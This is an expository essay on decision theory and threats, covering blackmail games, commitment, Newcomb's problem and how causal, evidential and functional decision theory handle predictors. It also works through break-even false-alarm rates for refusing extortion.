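# Refusing threats from agents who can predict you: logical dependence, commitment and reputation

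## Threats, predictors and three ways of choosing

A threatener demands something from a target and threatens harm if the target refuses. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has dealt with threats since the 1950s, mostly with the question of when a target should believe one. A newer question, from the branch of philosophy called decision theory, which studies what makes a choice rational, is how a target should respond to a threatener who decides whether to threaten by predicting that response. Several decision theorists have argued that the target should be the kind of agent who refuses, even after a threat has arrived and giving in would leave the target better off. Others hold that refusing at that point is a mistake.

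### A one-off blackmail game

Suppose a threatener has letters that would embarrass his target. He can leave her alone, or he can demand $1,000 and threaten to publish them if she refuses. Publication would cost her $5,000. It would also cost him $200, because it would expose him to prosecution. He keeps quiet if she pays, the two will never deal with each other again, and nobody else is watching.

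| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| He makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
| He threatens, she pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he stays silent | $0 | $0 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he publishes | −$200 | −$5,000 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working towards the first. The threatener makes the last decision when he chooses whether to publish after a refusal. Publishing costs him $200 and silence costs him nothing, so he stays silent. The target can work this out, so she refuses. The threatener can work that out too, so he knows a threat would gain him nothing.

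*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, describes a similar game, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. Ellsberg noted that threats are implausible almost by nature, because carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier 2002) reaches the same result in a formal model: if carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and he cannot commit himself to it, he cannot extract money with it. If he would instead profit from the harm, say by selling compromising letters to a newspaper, then in their model he carries out the threat and the victim pays nothing when the game has a fixed number of rounds. When it has no fixed end, the victim may go on paying indefinitely, and the threatener stays quiet to get the next payment.

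Backward induction is stricter than the most familiar test for a solution, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only his or her own strategy. Suppose a threatener makes a threat and plans to publish if the target refuses, and the target pays. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The threatener would drop his plan to publish if she refused, but because she pays, he never has to act on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains, the Nash test does not cover what would happen at points that play never reaches. The stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires each player's strategy to be the best reply at every point the game could reach. A threat is credible in this sense if the threatener would want to carry it out when the time came.

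### The power to bind oneself

A threatener can make an empty threat credible by giving up his freedom to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling made this the centre of his theory of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) gave the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and the seller can see the bet, the seller can no longer hold out for more, because the buyer really will not go higher.

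Threats work the same way. A threatener may not want to carry out the harm, either before or after a refusal, and still have good reason to commit himself to it, because if the threat secures compliance, he never has to carry it out. He can stake his reputation, sign a contract, or delegate the threat to an agent whose pay depends on following through. Ellsberg lists some of the same techniques and adds less respectable ones, such as leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, appearing irrational, or actually being irrational.

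In the letters game, suppose the threatener leaves the letters with an accomplice who will publish them on Friday unless the target pays, and whom nobody can call off. The target now makes the last decision. She pays $1,000 because she would otherwise lose $5,000. By giving up the option to back down, the threatener has made a worthless threat worth $1,000.

The credibility test now counts against the target. A plan to refuse whatever he does would serve her well, since a threatener who believed it would rather make no threat than lose $200. His making no threat and her planning to refuse form a Nash equilibrium. But once he has made the binding threat, refusing costs her $4,000 more than paying. Backward induction therefore rules out her plan to refuse, for the same reason that it ruled out his plan to publish when he was free to change his mind.

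Schelling described defences for the target. She can commit herself before the threat comes, make herself impossible to reach, or seem too obstinate or too dim to respond. All of these depend on timing, since "the time to show disbelief or obstinacy is before the threat is made". If the threatener misses the signs and commits himself anyway, both sides lose.

### A threatener who predicts

A target's obstinacy protects her only if the threatener notices it before he acts. Suppose he first forecasts how she would respond, and threatens her only if he expects to profit. With a binding threat and the figures above, he gains $1,000 if she pays and loses $200 if she refuses, so he expects a profit whenever he puts the chance of payment above one in six.

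A predictor is an agent who forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast. The method of forecasting matters less than one might think, although philosophers tend to describe exotic predictors, such as superintelligent computers or researchers with a copy of someone's source code. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, allow the predictor's representation of an agent to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. A programmer who reads an artificial agent's code and a shrewd judge of character both build a picture of how the other party decides, work out what choice that way of deciding would produce in the situation, and act on the answer before the other party has acted.

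The predictor does not have to be perfect either. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an artificial agent whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, and argue that this partial knowledge is enough to raise the problem. A predictor also does not need to have observed the agent's past conduct. This distinguishes prediction from reputation, which consists of the beliefs others form from observing that conduct.

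### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers were already arguing about predictors in a different setting, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B. After she leaves, the agent may take both boxes or only box B.

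Three theories of choice give their answers with the same general formula. The agent should choose the act *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) · U(*o*),

where U(*o*) is the value of an outcome *o*, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability that *o* would come about on the supposition that the agent does *a*. The theories disagree about what goes into that supposition.

Causal decision theory (CDT) favours the act with the best causal effects. A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does now can change whether the million is in box B, so she may as well take the extra thousand. If *q* is the probability that box B is full, she expects *q* × $1,000,000 from taking only box B and *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both, so she takes both whatever *q* is. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left box B empty, so she leaves with $1,000.

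Evidential decision theory (EDT) favours the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn she had done. It weights each outcome by its ordinary conditional probability, the chance of that outcome given the act. If an EDT agent learns that she took only box B, she can be 99% sure that it is full. Taking only box B therefore has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes, so she takes only box B.

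Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed or accurately modelled. She reasons that the predictor used a good model of her current thinking, so if that thinking leads her to take one box, the model almost certainly reached the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two working calculators, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even though neither affects the other. This link between events that follow from the output of the same computation is logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. How precisely it can be defined is a separate question.

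EDT and FDT agree about the boxes but disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smokers tend to die of a certain cancer, but only because an arterial lesion causes both the cancer and the love of smoking. Smoking does no harm, and the agent would enjoy it. Under the standard form of EDT, she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, she should smoke. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so an FDT agent keeps the probability of the lesion fixed when she imagines choosing differently.

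Defenders of taking both boxes usually explain the one-boxers' wealth by saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to the theory behind it. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* traces the disagreement to their assumption that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour should be judged by how good it is for the agent. Anyone who rejects that standard can agree that one-boxers end up richer and still recommend taking both boxes.

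### Choosing a policy in advance

The target of a threat usually knows what the predictor did, because the threat has arrived, whereas Newcomb's agent chooses without knowing. This difference matters for EDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code and can predict its choices perfectly. The researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the system will stop it. The researcher releases the virus only when quite sure that the system will pay.

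Once the virus is out, a CDT system pays, since paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. An EDT system also pays because, given that the virus is out, refusal would be worse news than payment. But a CDT reasoner choosing beforehand what kind of system to expose to this researcher would pick one that refuses.

The two answers differ because the system compares acts after the release, while the designer compares policies beforehand. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does for each thing it might observe. A payer is a target whose policy is to give in to the threat, and a refuser is a target whose policy is not to give in. Soares and Fallenstein trace the proposal that agents should decide by overall policy to the philosopher David Gauthier, whose 1994 work connects the rationality of an act with the disposition it expresses.

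An agent can hold to a good policy through precommitment, a binding step taken before the choice arises that removes or penalises an option. The house buyer's bet is an example. CDT agents are willing to precommit, and will pay for the chance when they foresee a problem. But precommitment often takes money, and it doesn't help someone who failed to foresee the threat. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent doesn't need to precommit, because she acts as she would ideally have precommitted to act.

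Acting in this way is updateless: the agent follows the policy that looked best before the present observation was made. Wei Dai proposed the idea in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, and it later took the name updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

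EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where *E* ranges over the ways the world might go, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. It then finds the best mapping, *f*\*, and on observing *X* it does whatever *f*\* prescribes for *X*. The observation selects an entry from the plan and plays no part in evaluating it.

Dai illustrated the consequences with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100. A fair coin lands heads, and a predictor asks for the $100. If the coin had landed tails, she would have given the agent $10,000, provided she had predicted that the agent would pay on heads. If her predictions are reliable, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for a policy of refusing. An agent that updates on heads keeps its money, while an updateless agent pays even though it knows it will get nothing in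 return.

An agent that chooses by policy still needs a way to tell which parts of the world depend on its policy. Soares and Fallenstein show this by changing the virus story so that the researcher copies the source code before the system can rewrite itself. An updateless version of CDT would refuse in the original story, but here it pays, because nothing the system does now can causally affect what the researcher reads in the old copy. To refuse, the system has to treat its own choice and the choice the researcher derives from the copy as results of the same computation. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory appeared in 2010, and independently to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. FDT, which followed in 2017, is based on it. Yudkowsky and Soares usually present FDT as a choice among acts, but they note that their preferred version chooses among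 policies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

Reasoning is acausal if it takes into account links between a choice and the world other than the choice's causal effects. Suppose a threatener forecasts on Monday what his target will do, and she refuses on Friday. If the forecast matches her refusal, it is because both depend on the way she decides, not because her refusal changed the earlier forecast. A target who signs away her power to pay on Sunday, before the forecast, and lets the threatener see the papers may be just as safe from him, but she is protected by the ordinary causal effects of what she did.

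## The argument for refusing a threatener who predicts you

Soares and Fallenstein's virus story, which they call counterfactual blackmail, contains the whole argument for refusing. Once the virus is out, paying $100 million is cheaper than losing $150 million, and a system that follows CDT or EDT compares only those two amounts, so it pays. But a system that would refuse never faces that choice, because the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

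Only payment can stop the virus, so the researcher cannot back down if the system refuses. If he could still call it off, the system could justify refusing by ordinary backward induction. He forecasts the system's response because the crash would hurt him too.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a simpler version of the problem, called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends the target a letter when it starts, and he cannot stop it once it is running. He predicts the target perfectly, and he runs the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving the letter. Should she pay if the letter arrives?

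Refusing looks much more reckless here because the demand is a thousandth of the harm, compared with two thirds in the virus story, but the two cases have the same structure.

To evaluate an act, an agent has to imagine a world in which she does it. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) describes this as a kind of editing, in which the agent adds the act to her current picture of the world and then changes whatever else her decision theory tells her to change. An EDT agent changes a great deal, a CDT agent as little as possible, and an FDT agent something in between.

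A CDT agent who has received the letter takes it as given that the program is running and compares the effects of paying and refusing. If she pays, the program stops and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, the program publishes and she loses $1,000,000. Nothing she does now can cause the letter not to have come, so she treats its arrival as fixed in both cases and pays.

An EDT agent takes the letter as evidence and asks which act would be better news. Given the letter, she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she also pays. (Strictly, if the blackmailer never errs, a letter and a refusal never occur together, and a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. A tiny chance of error is enough to give these figures.) She did well in Newcomb's problem because she took account of the correlation between her choice and the prediction. Here she has already learned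 what the prediction was, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

An FDT agent treats the letter differently. In slightly simplified notation, a CDT agent who has observed *x* picks the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*),

where V is the value of the result and "do" means setting a variable by hand and recalculating everything that depends on it. An FDT agent picks the *a* that maximises

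E(V | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)),

where FDT(*x*) is the output of her decision procedure when *x* is its input. In the CDT formula the observation is a fixed fact. In the FDT formula it only identifies which output she is setting, in this case the output of her procedure when the input is a blackmail letter. The blackmailer's forecast depends on that output, and the letter depends on the forecast.

If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment and runs the program, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", he predicts refusal and never runs it, and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even though considering refusal means imagining that the letter she is holding never came.

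If the predictor is perfect, however, she never receives the letter. The blackmailer predicts that she would refuse and doesn't send one, so she never has to act on her policy. A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* concludes that, with a perfect predictor, it is logically impossible for an FDT agent to refuse and lose everything. According to the forum post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, when a predictor forecasts what someone would do in a situation that may never arise, an individual decision starts to turn into a game, and theories like FDT can look irrational in the odd case where the situation does arise.

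The target can't do better still by being a refuser until a letter arrives and then switching to CDT, because the blackmailer predicts what she will do once she has the letter, and a target who would switch then is a payer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is why an FDT agent who did receive the letter would not want to change how she decides. CDT and EDT agents, by contrast, would pay up to $1,000 in advance for a binding commitment to refuse if the predictor is perfect.

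### The premises

Without the viruses and letters, the argument has three premises:

1. The threatener threatens only those targets he expects to pay.
2. His forecast of what a target will do depends on her policy.
3. A target should compare policies by their total expected results, which include how often each policy attracts a threat.

Given the first two premises, targets who would give in receive threats and those who would refuse do not. Given the third, the target should be the kind of agent that refuses, and should refuse any threat that does arrive.

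Suppose the threatener would make his threat whether or not he expected the target to pay. Perhaps he loses nothing by carrying out the harm, or he sends the same letter to everyone on a list. He might also threaten refusers to take away the advantage of being one. Refusing then never prevents a threat. It saves the target the payment but brings on the harm, so she should pay whenever the demand is smaller than the harm.

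A threatener who only wants money doesn't quite satisfy the premise either, because he will threaten anyone from whom he expects a profit, which can include people who will probably refuse. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice has a button that would destroy $10,000 of Bob's money and cost her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If she is bound to press it when he refuses, her threat is profitable on average as long as the chance of payment is above one in three. The mechanical blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so he needs to be about 99.9% sure of payment. Other things being equal, then, the more a refusal would cost a threatener, the surer he must be of payment before he makes the threat.

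Now suppose the threatener does want to avoid refusers, but bases his forecast on the target's income, or on what most people in her position do. His forecast is then the same whatever she decides. If most of her neighbours are payers, she gets the letter too, and refusing costs her $1,000,000. It is harder to say what counts as the right kind of dependence. If the threatener watches the target adopt her policy and then makes his forecast, the link between policy and forecast is causal. In retro blackmail, the variant in which the researcher reads an old copy of the system's code, the link is only logical.

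The theories disagree about the third premise. A CDT agent can accept that refusers receive fewer threats, and she would design a refuser if asked. She denies only that this gives her a reason to refuse once the letter has arrived.

Soares and Fallenstein defend choosing by policy by arguing that it gives an agent more options. She can still adopt the policy of doing whatever looks best after each new observation, as CDT and EDT agents do, but she can also adopt a better policy if there is one. She therefore cannot do worse on average than an agent who always updates first, if the average is taken before the observations come in. A critic can reply that this is the wrong time to take it, since the threat has already arrived by the time the target has to choose.

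Some of the disagreement may be about what a decision theory is for. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses the complaint that FDT isn't attempting the same task as CDT and EDT, and tries calling it "commitment theory" instead. Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, compares the policy standard to that of an engineer who wants to build an agent that does as well as possible over its whole lifetime. He grants that, in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better by this measure if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this shows that FDT gives the right advice.

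Schwarz also points out that the engineer could instead build a refuser by giving a CDT agent a strong sense of pride. If she would rather ruin the blackmailer along with herself than submit to him, refusing is the right choice by CDT's standard. In mechanical blackmail, she would have to value not giving in at more than $999,000. The case for her refusing doesn't need the third premise, because her pride changes what the outcomes are worth to her.

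### When the predictor makes mistakes

Real threateners misjudge people, so a refuser will sometimes receive a threat anyway. Whether refusing is still the better policy depends on how often this happens.

Let *c* be the demand and *L* the harm. Let *t* be the probability that the threatener threatens a payer, and let *q* be the false-alarm rate, the probability that he threatens a refuser. A payer loses *c* whenever a threat comes, so her expected loss is *tc*. A refuser loses *L* whenever a threat comes, so her expected loss is *qL*. Refusing is the better policy when

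*qL* < *tc*, or equivalently *q*/*t* < *c*/*L*.

The left side of the second version measures how well the threatener distinguishes refusers from payers, and the right side is the demand as a fraction of the harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the same point in words, that a target should refuse if refusing makes a threat sufficiently less likely, and the inequality specifies how much less likely the threat has to be.

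If the threatener ignores the target's policy, *t* and *q* are equal and the condition reduces to *L* < *c*, so the target should refuse only if meeting the demand would be worse for her than the threatened harm. If he never threatens refusers, *q* is zero and she should refuse any demand, however small. The overall frequency of threats doesn't affect which policy is better, because dividing both *t* and *q* by a thousand leaves their ratio unchanged. When refusing is better, the difference *tc* − *qL* is the most that a risk-neutral CDT or EDT agent would pay beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse.

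The formula assumes that paying prevents further demands and that the threatener always carries out a refused threat. If the threatener carries out only a fraction *r* of refused threats, a refuser's expected loss falls to *qrL*, and she can tolerate more false alarms. If paying is likely to bring further demands, *c* should include those too, which also favours refusing.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case of this kind, in which the mechanical blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. He always threatens payers, so *t* is 1. A payer loses $1,000, while a refuser loses $900 on average (0.09% of $1,000,000). An FDT agent therefore refuses. The two losses would be equal if the chance of error were 0.1%.

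The $100 saving is an average, and the refusers' losses are very uneven. If a million payers and a million refusers all face this blackmailer, the payers lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. The refusers lose about $900 million in total, but about 900 of them lose $1,000,000 each and the rest lose nothing. An FDT agent who receives a letter knows she is one of the 900 and still refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares then write that the FDT agent would pay if the chance of error were "0.011%", which cannot be right on their own numbers. A false-alarm rate of 0.011% gives a refuser an expected loss of $110, so the case for refusing is stronger than at 0.09%. They probably meant 0.11%, which gives an expected loss of $1,100 and makes paying the better policy by $100.

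The break-even point varies enormously from case to case. The table assumes that the threatener always threatens payers.

| Case | Demand | Harm to the target | Refuse if the false-alarm rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% |
| The letters game with a binding threat | $1,000 | $5,000 | 20% |
| Alice's button | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
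| A $1 demand | $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

In counterfactual blackmail, the system should refuse even if the researcher would wrongly release the virus against six refusers in ten. If he is equally likely to misjudge payers and refusers, with an error rate *e*, then *t* is 1 − *e*, *q* is *e*, and the condition becomes *e* < *c*/(*c* + *L*). Refusing is then the better policy if he is right at least a little more than 60% of the time, whereas the mechanical blackmailer would need to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

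These figures treat losing $1,000,000 as a thousand times as bad as losing $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares can assume this because they use dollars to measure how much the agent values an outcome. With real money, a loss a thousand times as large is usually more than a thousand times as bad if it ruins someone. If losing $1,000,000 were 5,000 times as bad for the agent as losing $1,000, the break-even rate in mechanical blackmail would fall from 0.1% to 0.02%.

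### Small demands backed by enormous harm

An FDT agent may give in to a threat if the predictor is imperfect. The smaller the demand is compared with the harm, the more accurate the predictor has to be before she will refuse.

Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000. If he always threatens payers, refusing is the better policy only if he threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Even if he predicts people so well that he mistakenly threatens only one refuser in 100,000, a refuser's expected loss is $10, while a payer loses $1. If he threatens one refuser in a hundred, the refuser's expected loss is $10,000. In both cases an FDT agent pays the dollar.

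This matters for Schwarz's main example against FDT, in which someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz finds it absurd that FDT recommends refusing. But he specifies that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, not infallible, and whether FDT does recommend refusing depends on what "extremely reliable" means. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only when the false-alarm rate is below one in a million. Above that rate she pays, as Schwarz would. His objection still fully applies to cases where the rate is low enough that she refuses.

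Another critic, who writes under the name omnizoid, chose a case far below it. Heighn's *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* quotes the example, in which a blackmailer threatens one person every year, and the chance that this person would not give in is one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). With odds like that and any realistic mix of payers and refusers, an FDT agent would refuse to pay a cent to save $1,000,000.

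But the figure in omnizoid's example is the share of threatened people who are refusers, whereas the formula needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of refusers who are threatened. The two can differ greatly. Suppose there are a million payers and a thousand refusers, and a blackmailer threatens all of the payers and a hundred of the refusers. He can truthfully claim a success rate of 99.99%, but he has threatened one refuser in ten. With the stakes of mechanical blackmail, a refuser's expected loss is $100,000, compared with $1,000 for a payer. The blackmailer's success rate is high mainly because refusers are rare. To judge whether refusing works, a target would need to know how many refusers the blackmailer left alone, which a list of his past threats doesn't show.

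She also has to allow for the chance that he isn't predicting her at all. Suppose that, before any threat arrives, she is 99% confident that a potential blackmailer is a perfect predictor who avoids refusers, and thinks there is a 1% chance that he threatens everybody. Her false-alarm rate is then 1%, which is ten times the break-even rate for mechanical blackmail, so her better policy is to pay. Refusing would be better only if she were more than 99.9% confident that he chooses his targets by predicting what they will do. For the $1 demand, the chance that he threatens everybody would have to be less than one in a million.

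## What links your choice to the prediction

The argument for refusing requires the threatener's forecast to depend on the target's policy. But if he makes the forecast by reading an old copy of her code, or by working out how someone who thinks like her would respond, nothing she does now can affect it. Defenders of FDT therefore have to explain in what other sense the forecast depends on her policy.

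### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators, one in Paris and the other in Tokyo, are both adding 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Both calculators therefore depend on what the sum is, though neither depends on the other. A cosmic ray could corrupt one of the displays, so nobody can infer one from the other with certainty, but this unreliability weakens the link without removing it.

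Logical dependence can exist alongside causation. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the calculator shows, her note depends causally on the display and logically on the sum, since she would have written something else if the sum had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A bare correlation does not involve subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match, but the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris office had bought a green one.

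Logical dependence is harder to distinguish from a common cause, because any two calculators on Earth share some history that might explain why they agree. But logical dependence doesn't require a shared history. A calculator built on the far side of the universe, by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, would give the same answer. Nor does a common cause always involve logical dependence. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking and cancer have a common cause but no computation in common.

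Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion using only causal reasoning. A CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to take one box if it takes effect before the prediction, because the predictor responds to how she decides and the commitment makes the million more likely. She will decline a binding commitment not to smoke that takes effect before the cancer spreads, because the lesion doesn't respond to how she decides and the commitment does nothing for her health.

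### Changing the output instead of the act

Textbook decision problems weigh acts against possible states of the world that must be independent of the acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that it isn't obvious which kind of independence to require. Requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, and requiring causal independence leads to CDT. An FDT agent treats something as fixed only if it doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure.

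The difference is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical computer programs. Soares and Fallenstein give each program 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs run in separate places and cannot communicate.

A CDT agent can represent this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate defecting, she sets her own act to "defect", cuts the arrows leading into it and recalculates everything downstream. Her twin's act isn't downstream of hers, so she leaves its probability of cooperating at some number *p*. She expects 2*p* points from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so she defects whatever *p* is. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each.

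An FDT agent adds to the diagram the output of the decision function that both programs compute, and draws an arrow from it to each program's act. She sets that output and lets both acts change with it. She gets 2 points if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so she cooperates. As Levinstein and Soares put it, an agent who controls the output of her own algorithm also controls the output of her twin's, because they are the same algorithm.

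The diagram for blackmail has the same form, with the threatener's forecast in place of the twin's act. No arrow runs from the target's act back to the forecast, so an FDT agent can refuse without believing that she is changing the past.

But someone has to supply the diagram, and researchers have no account of how to infer logical arrows that compares to their well-developed account of how to infer causal ones from observations and experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Their results show what an FDT agent would do if she already had the right diagram.

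### Retro blackmail

In retro blackmail, a variant of the virus story, the researcher makes his forecast from a copy of the AI system's original code. Paying still costs the system $100 million, and refusing costs it $150 million. After the researcher gets the copy, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can install a patch that would commit it to refusing. He takes this possibility into account.

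The system would benefit from installing the patch, because the researcher could then work out from the old code that it would do so and would leave the system alone. But a system that follows CDT declines. It reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on what a separate instance of the old code would do, which it cannot now affect. If that instance would install the patch, no virus is coming and the system doesn't need the patch. If that instance would decline, the virus is coming and the system will be better off if it is free to pay.

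According to Soares and Fallenstein, such a system might pay to avoid the patch. The amount depends on *r*, the probability it assigns to the other instance declining. It expects to lose $150 million × *r* with the patch and $100 million × *r* without it, so avoiding the patch is worth up to $50 million × *r*. If the system is certain that the other instance would decline, it will pay $49 million, which still leaves it $1 million better off by its own reckoning. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the system pays him another $100 million. It loses $149 million in total, while a system that accepted the patch would have lost nothing.

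A CDT system's choice depends on the order of events. If the researcher were going to read its code after the patch, the system would install the patch, because doing so would cause a favourable forecast. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would protect itself against predictors who examine it later, but would stay exposed to anyone who already had its original code. They therefore don't expect self-improvement to remove the weakness.

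A defender of CDT can point out that the original code is a common cause of both the system and the researcher's copy, and that nobody thinks an agent should give up smoking if smoking and cancer merely share a cause. An FDT agent would reply that the researcher is computing the same function that the system is computing now. If the system imagines installing the patch while an accurate calculation of the same choice gives the opposite result, it is imagining something impossible, like two working calculators giving different answers to the same sum.

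### Evidential blackmail

EDT has the opposite weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein demonstrate with a problem they call evidential blackmail. An AI system has invested in a company whose chief executive may be about to resign over a scandal. The system puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He then sends the system a message asking for $100 million if and only if exactly one of these is true:

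- there is no scandal, and the system will pay on receiving the message;
- there is a scandal, and the system will refuse on receiving the message.

The message explains the whole procedure but doesn't reveal which of the two is true.

An EDT system that receives the message pays, because a system that receives it and pays has no scandal and loses $100 million, while one that receives it and refuses has a scandal and loses $150 million. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, as a comparison of the two policies shows.

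| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the message | Message arrives, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse on receiving the message | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The chance of a scandal is the same in both rows, so a system that pays is in effect buying good news from the researcher. It loses $99.6 million more on average, all of which goes to him.

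A CDT system refuses because paying cannot prevent the scandal. An FDT system also refuses, but it differs on what would have happened if it had paid. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a version called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of the two". A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000 and gets a letter asking for $1,000 on the same terms. Suppose she refuses and does have termites. If she follows CDT, she thinks that if she had paid, she would still have got the letter and the termites and would be $1,000 poorer, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. If she follows FDT, she thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had termites but the letter would never have come.

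In the LessWrong entry *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the dilemma blackmail because the predictor didn't put the termites there. The dilemma does test whether a theory lets agents ignore a correlation they can't control, as the target of a real threat also has to do.

### Replies on behalf of EDT

Systems that would pay are 249 times as likely to receive the message as systems that would refuse. A defender of EDT can correctly point out that, among systems that receive it, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. But comparing only the recipients leaves out the main cost of being a payer, which is the greater chance of receiving the message.

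The defender could instead adopt an updateless form of EDT, using the averages in the table to choose a policy before any message arrives. It would then choose to refuse. Evidential blackmail is therefore a problem for EDT agents that update on the message before choosing. Even an ordinary EDT system would pay up to $99.6 million beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse, and if it expected the scheme, it could block the researcher's messages.

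The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the best-known defence of EDT, the tickle defence. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices this desire, the "tickle", already has whatever evidence it provides about the lesion. Her self-knowledge screens off the correlation, meaning that smoking and cancer are no longer correlated once she takes the desire into account. Smoking then gives her no further evidence about her health, so an EDT agent can smoke.

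Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this works for the smoking lesion. They add that if everyone followed EDT as usually described, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation, and recommend that philosophers abandon the example. Schwarz says Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that the medical cases usually brought against EDT would have to be highly unusual.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, however, the tickle defence doesn't help in XOR blackmail, because an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge would still pay. Suppose she reasons that she is a payer, so the predictor must have forecast payment, so the letter means she has no termites and she can safely keep her $1,000. If this reasoning led her to refuse, a perfect predictor would have forecast refusal, and the letter would mean that she did have termites. A desire to smoke exists before the agent deliberates,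 but the predictor forecasts the outcome of her deliberation, so she can't learn the forecast and then choose independently of it.

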